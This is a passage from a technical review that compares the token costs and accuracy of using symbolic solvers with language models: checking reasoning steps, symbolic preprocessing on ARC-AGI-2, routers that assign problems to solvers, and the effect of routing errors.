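- w be the tokens needed to write a step or a premise
- t be the tokens in one attempt to translate a step or a premise
- a be the average number of attempts per translation
- m be the number of premises the checker adds
- j be the tokens a model judge writes per judgment
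- r be the average number of times the model rewrites a step
- T be the tokens in one attempt to translate the whole problem.

The costs are then roughly:

- Post-hoc checking: nw + nat + m(w + at + j)
- Solver given the whole problem: aT
- Step-by-step checking during generation: nw + n(1 + r)(at + j) + nrw(n + 1)/2

The first formula follows VeriCoT, which translates every step and may also have to write, translate and judge premises. The last term of the third formula accounts for LogicTrack having the model regenerate the rest of the trace after a failed step, which is about half the trace on average.

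For a ten-step trace, suppose that w is 50, t is 100, j is 20 and T is 600. Suppose also that each translation takes 1.2 attempts on average and that VeriCoT adds five premises. In step-by-step checking, suppose that 30% of attempts at a step fail and the model may rewrite each step up to twice, so r is 0.3 + 0.3², or 0.39. These numbers are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Writing | Translating | Judging | Total tokens |
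|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, unchecked | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Post-hoc checking | 750 | 1,800 | 100 | 2,650 |
| Solver given the whole problem | 0 | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| Step-by-step checking | 1,570 | 1,670 | 280 | 3,520 |

If the model stopped after each step instead of writing to the end, step-by-step checking would use about 2,640 tokens, almost the same as post-hoc checking. Full rewrites matter more in long traces. A 30-step trace uses three times as many tokens as a ten-step trace with post-hoc checking, but nearly five times as many with step-by-step checking and full rewrites.

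Post-hoc checking also uses more tokens if the system generates a new trace after each rejection. VeriCoT rejected 54.8% of traces on ProofWriter. At that rate, one round of revision would raise the average from 2,650 tokens to about 4,100.

The formula leaves out the text the model reads. Every translation call has to include the step and the vocabulary so far, and a call that looks for premises may include a long source document. The formula also assumes the translator starts writing logical formulas immediately, but a reasoning model may think for thousands of tokens first, which can cancel the tokens saved by using a solver. On the largest logic grids in Ishay and Lee's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about as many tokens with a solver as without one.

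Post-hoc checks can run while the user reads the answer, but step-by-step checks make the model wait for each verdict. The example above has about 14 checks, so if each took three seconds, the pauses would add about 42 seconds. A solver that handles the whole problem requires only one wait, which is usually short but can be very long if the search is hard.

### What the experiments measured

Of the measured methods, SymCode's Python scripts come closest to a single translation of the whole problem. They used less than a quarter as many tokens as chain of thought, and less than half as many as the two other methods that reasoned in words. Corrections added 27% to the average token count. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 needed corrections most often, on more than 28% of problems.

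The first retry tends to help most. He and Wang found that when GPT-4o wrote Prolog for GSM-Hard without an example, the second attempt added 14 of the 22 points gained over ten attempts. A limit of two or three attempts would therefore have captured most of the benefit.

Hu and colleagues give no token counts or running times for LogicTrack, so its gains can't be compared with the computation they require. They also tried two wider searches on the SARA tax questions. Beam search keeps several partial traces and checks up to two continuations of each, so with three traces it could check six candidates per step. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly returns to promising partial traces and extends them. The table gives answer accuracy, then the share of unverified steps, both in percent.

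| Search | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LogicTrack | 73.2 / 10.8 | 63.6 / 9.9 |
| Beam search | 69.1 / 23.8 | 65.4 / 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 72.1 / 26.8 | 64.3 / 13.5 |

The wider searches left more steps unverified with both models. Llama's best gain in accuracy was about five questions out of 272, so there is little reason to use wider searches here.

### Symbolic preprocessing or more samples

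A developer with spare computation could instead have the model answer several times and take a vote. In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues compare this with symbolic preprocessing on ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The system first identifies the objects in each grid. It then looks for 22 kinds of change, such as filling the hole inside an object, and keeps those that recur across the examples. The main model, Grok-4, receives the result as a hint. Preprocessing runs once per puzzle and costs S, while each sample costs C, so N samples cost NC.

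| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 15.0% | C |
| N samples with a vote | 17.5% | NC |
| Hint and one sample | 20.5% | S + C |
| Hint and N samples | 24.4% | S + NC |

The hint helped more than the vote did, but the public set has only 120 puzzles, so the gap between 17.5% and 20.5% is about four puzzles. The hint also costs less than voting if the preprocessing cost S is less than (N − 1)C, where N is the number of samples and C is the cost of each. The system drew between 3 and 10 samples, so preprocessing would have to cost less than two samples at the low end and less than nine at the high end.

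It is unclear whether it did. The preprocessing is only partly symbolic, because one language model describes unclear shapes and another looks for the patterns five times per example. Das and colleagues did not log prices and running times consistently across providers.

On KiVA, a test of visual analogies with pictures of everyday objects, a similar hint raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 30.7% to 51.0% and increased its token use by 58%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the score only from 76.0% to 79.0% and increased token use by 30%. The same kind of preprocessing can therefore improve accuracy much more for one model than for another, relative to the extra tokens used.

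### Choosing a solver for each problem

Another way to control costs is to use a solver only where it helps, and to choose one that suits the problem. The component that makes this choice is called a router. Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, built a system that works like this:

1. A language model splits the input into separate questions, picks out the parts of each, such as premises and answer options, and names the type of reasoning required.
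2. The router sends each question to the solver for that type.
3. A language model translates the question into that solver's language.
4. The solver runs, and a language model turns its output into an answer.

For example, in one question, all basketball players are tall, tall people wear large shoes, and people with large shoes wear large clothes. Yuri doesn't wear large clothes, and the task is to decide whether he is an American basketball player. This question goes to Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic. A puzzle about the order of seven objects goes to MiniZinc.

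The system received problems from five mixed datasets, with no indication of which dataset each came from. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 99.3%. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent. In the middle column, the model reasoned in words but received the router's label for the problem.

| Problems | Solver | Chain of thought | With the router's label | With the solver |
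|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Pyke | 84.4 | 90.2 | 99.4 |
| ProofWriter | Pyke | 43.5 | 52.5 | 94.7 |
| FOLIO | Prover9 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 69.1 |
| Ordering seven objects | MiniZinc | 67.9 | 71.0 | 95.6 |
| Matching patients to clinical trials | Z3 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| All five mixed | – | 65.1 | 70.7 | 92.1 |

The headline gain of 21.4 points on the mixed set is over chain of thought with the label, and the gain over ordinary chain of thought is 27.0 points. However, these gains were measured with GPT-4o, which is an old model. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested solved nearly all the PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and ordering puzzles by chain of thought, so a solver would improve their accuracy on those puzzles much less.

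DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 73.4% on the mixed set with solvers and 34.9% with ordinary chain of thought. The chain-of-thought score is suspicious because it includes a score of only 24.8% on PrOntoQA, where guessing between true and false gives about 50%. The scoring program may have missed many of DeepSeek's answers.

To test the router, the researchers also assigned solvers at random, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 29.0%. A random choice among four solvers is right a quarter of the time, and those correct choices alone would give about 23% accuracy, so the wrong solver rarely produced a right answer. This shows that choosing the wrong solver greatly reduces accuracy, but not that four solvers are necessary. A fairer test would compare the router with one general solver, such as Z3, used for every problem.

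Xu and colleagues then put three random problems into each prompt and counted a success only if all three answers were right. GPT-4o scored 54.4% with the solvers and 27.3% with chain of thought. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores without solvers to "reasoning drift", in which errors on one problem interfere with the next.

That explanation doesn't fit the numbers. If the three problems were independent, chain of thought, at 65.1% per problem, would get all three right 27.6% of the time (0.651³), which is almost exactly its actual score. On the same assumption, the solver system would score 78.1% (0.921³), but its actual score was 24 points lower. The solver system still did better overall, but combining the problems hurt it far more, perhaps because it had to separate them first.

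### Smaller models can route but not translate

Small models were much better at choosing a solver than at writing formulas for it. The table shows percentages on the mixed set. The last column is for models trained on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations.

| Model | Right solver chosen | Best result without a solver | With solvers | With solvers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 48.7 | 8.0 | 41.0 |
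| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7 | 60.8 | 12.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9 | 56.0 | 26.2 | 59.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B chose solvers about as well as GPT-4o but solved only an eighth of the problems with them. Between 60% and 80% of the small models' errors came from formulas with invalid syntax. Training helped a great deal, but afterwards only the coding model did better with solvers than without them.

GPT-4o's errors were mostly formulas that ran but had the wrong meaning, or misreadings of the solver's output. Retrying after an error message could help the small models but would rarely help GPT-4o, whose mistakes usually produce no error message. Every stage except the solver run uses a language model, so routing also adds to the running cost. The paper's main results don't include token counts or running times.

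### A router that makes no model calls

The router that Sadhu and colleagues built for the Raspberry Pi avoids this overhead. It sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to solvers, and word problems to Phi-4-mini, a small language model.

The router first replaces the words in the question with 12 kinds of symbol, so "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. It then runs a finite automaton for each category. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. If no automaton accepts the question, the router sends it to the language model.

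A learning algorithm called L* built the automata by querying Phi-4-mini on whether questions belonged to a category and testing the results on 40 labelled examples. After training, sorting a question takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

The table compares the router with other ways of using the same model on 100 test questions, 25 from each category. Energy is in milliwatt-hours per question.

| Method | Right answers | Mean time | Energy |
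|---|---|---|---|
| Router, 30 tokens per word problem | 78.0% | 6.9 s | 33.1 |
| Router, 512 tokens per word problem | 98.3% | – | 141.3 |
| Program of Thoughts | 72.0% | 60.9 s | 94.7 |
| Model chooses among the same solvers | 58.7% | 16.4 s | 75.0 |

The router can't be highly accurate while using little energy. With 30 tokens, it solved 12% of the word problems. With 512, it solved 93% but used more energy than Program of Thoughts. An earlier version with hand-written routing rules took more than two minutes on a typical word problem with 512 tokens.

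The clearest evidence for routing in advance comes from the other three categories, which the length limit on word problems doesn't affect. The router got every question in them right, while the model that chose its own tool got about 77% right. That model often failed to call the logic solver or wrote the call incorrectly.

The router put every test question in the right category, but so did the hand-written rules. The categories are easy to tell apart because they come from datasets with very different formats. Xu and colleagues' mixed set has the same weakness, since the right solver depends on which dataset a problem came from.

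### What a routing mistake costs

Sadhu and colleagues also tried a simpler learning method, which misrouted 14% of the questions, but accuracy at the 30-token setting fell only from 78.0% to 74.3%. Most of the mistakes were word problems sent to a solver, and the model would have got most of those wrong anyway. Misrouting reduces accuracy only by the difference between how the two routes would have done on the misrouted questions.

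He and Wang's results for GPT-4o let us estimate the value of a router if half the problems are logic grids from ZebraLogic and half are science questions from EntailmentBank.

| Policy | ZebraLogic | EntailmentBank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought for everything | 28.2% | 81.8% | 55.0% |
| Solver for everything | 71.7% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
| Perfect routing | 71.7% | 81.8% | 76.8% |
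| Routing that is right 98% of the time | 70.8% | 80.7% | 75.8% |

Routing adds more than 20 points here, and a 2% error rate reduces that gain by only one point. Routing breaks even with using chain of thought for everything when the router is right about 56% of the time, so even a router that was right 60% of the time would do slightly better.

This calculation assumes that routing mistakes are random, but real routers make correlated errors. A router that relies on wording may misroute every problem written in an unfamiliar style. Suppose 20% of problems are logic grids told as stories, no harder than the others, and the router sends every one to chain of thought. Average accuracy would then be about 68%, even if the router made no other mistakes. A test set without such stories would not reveal these errors.

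Correlated errors can also do less harm than random ones if they fall mostly on easy problems. Xu and colleagues' system misclassified ordering puzzles more often when they had three objects than when they had seven, because shorter texts gave it fewer clues. A language model can often solve such small puzzles without help, so misrouting them to chain of thought would do little harm. But this system sends them to the wrong solver, which usually prevents a correct answer.
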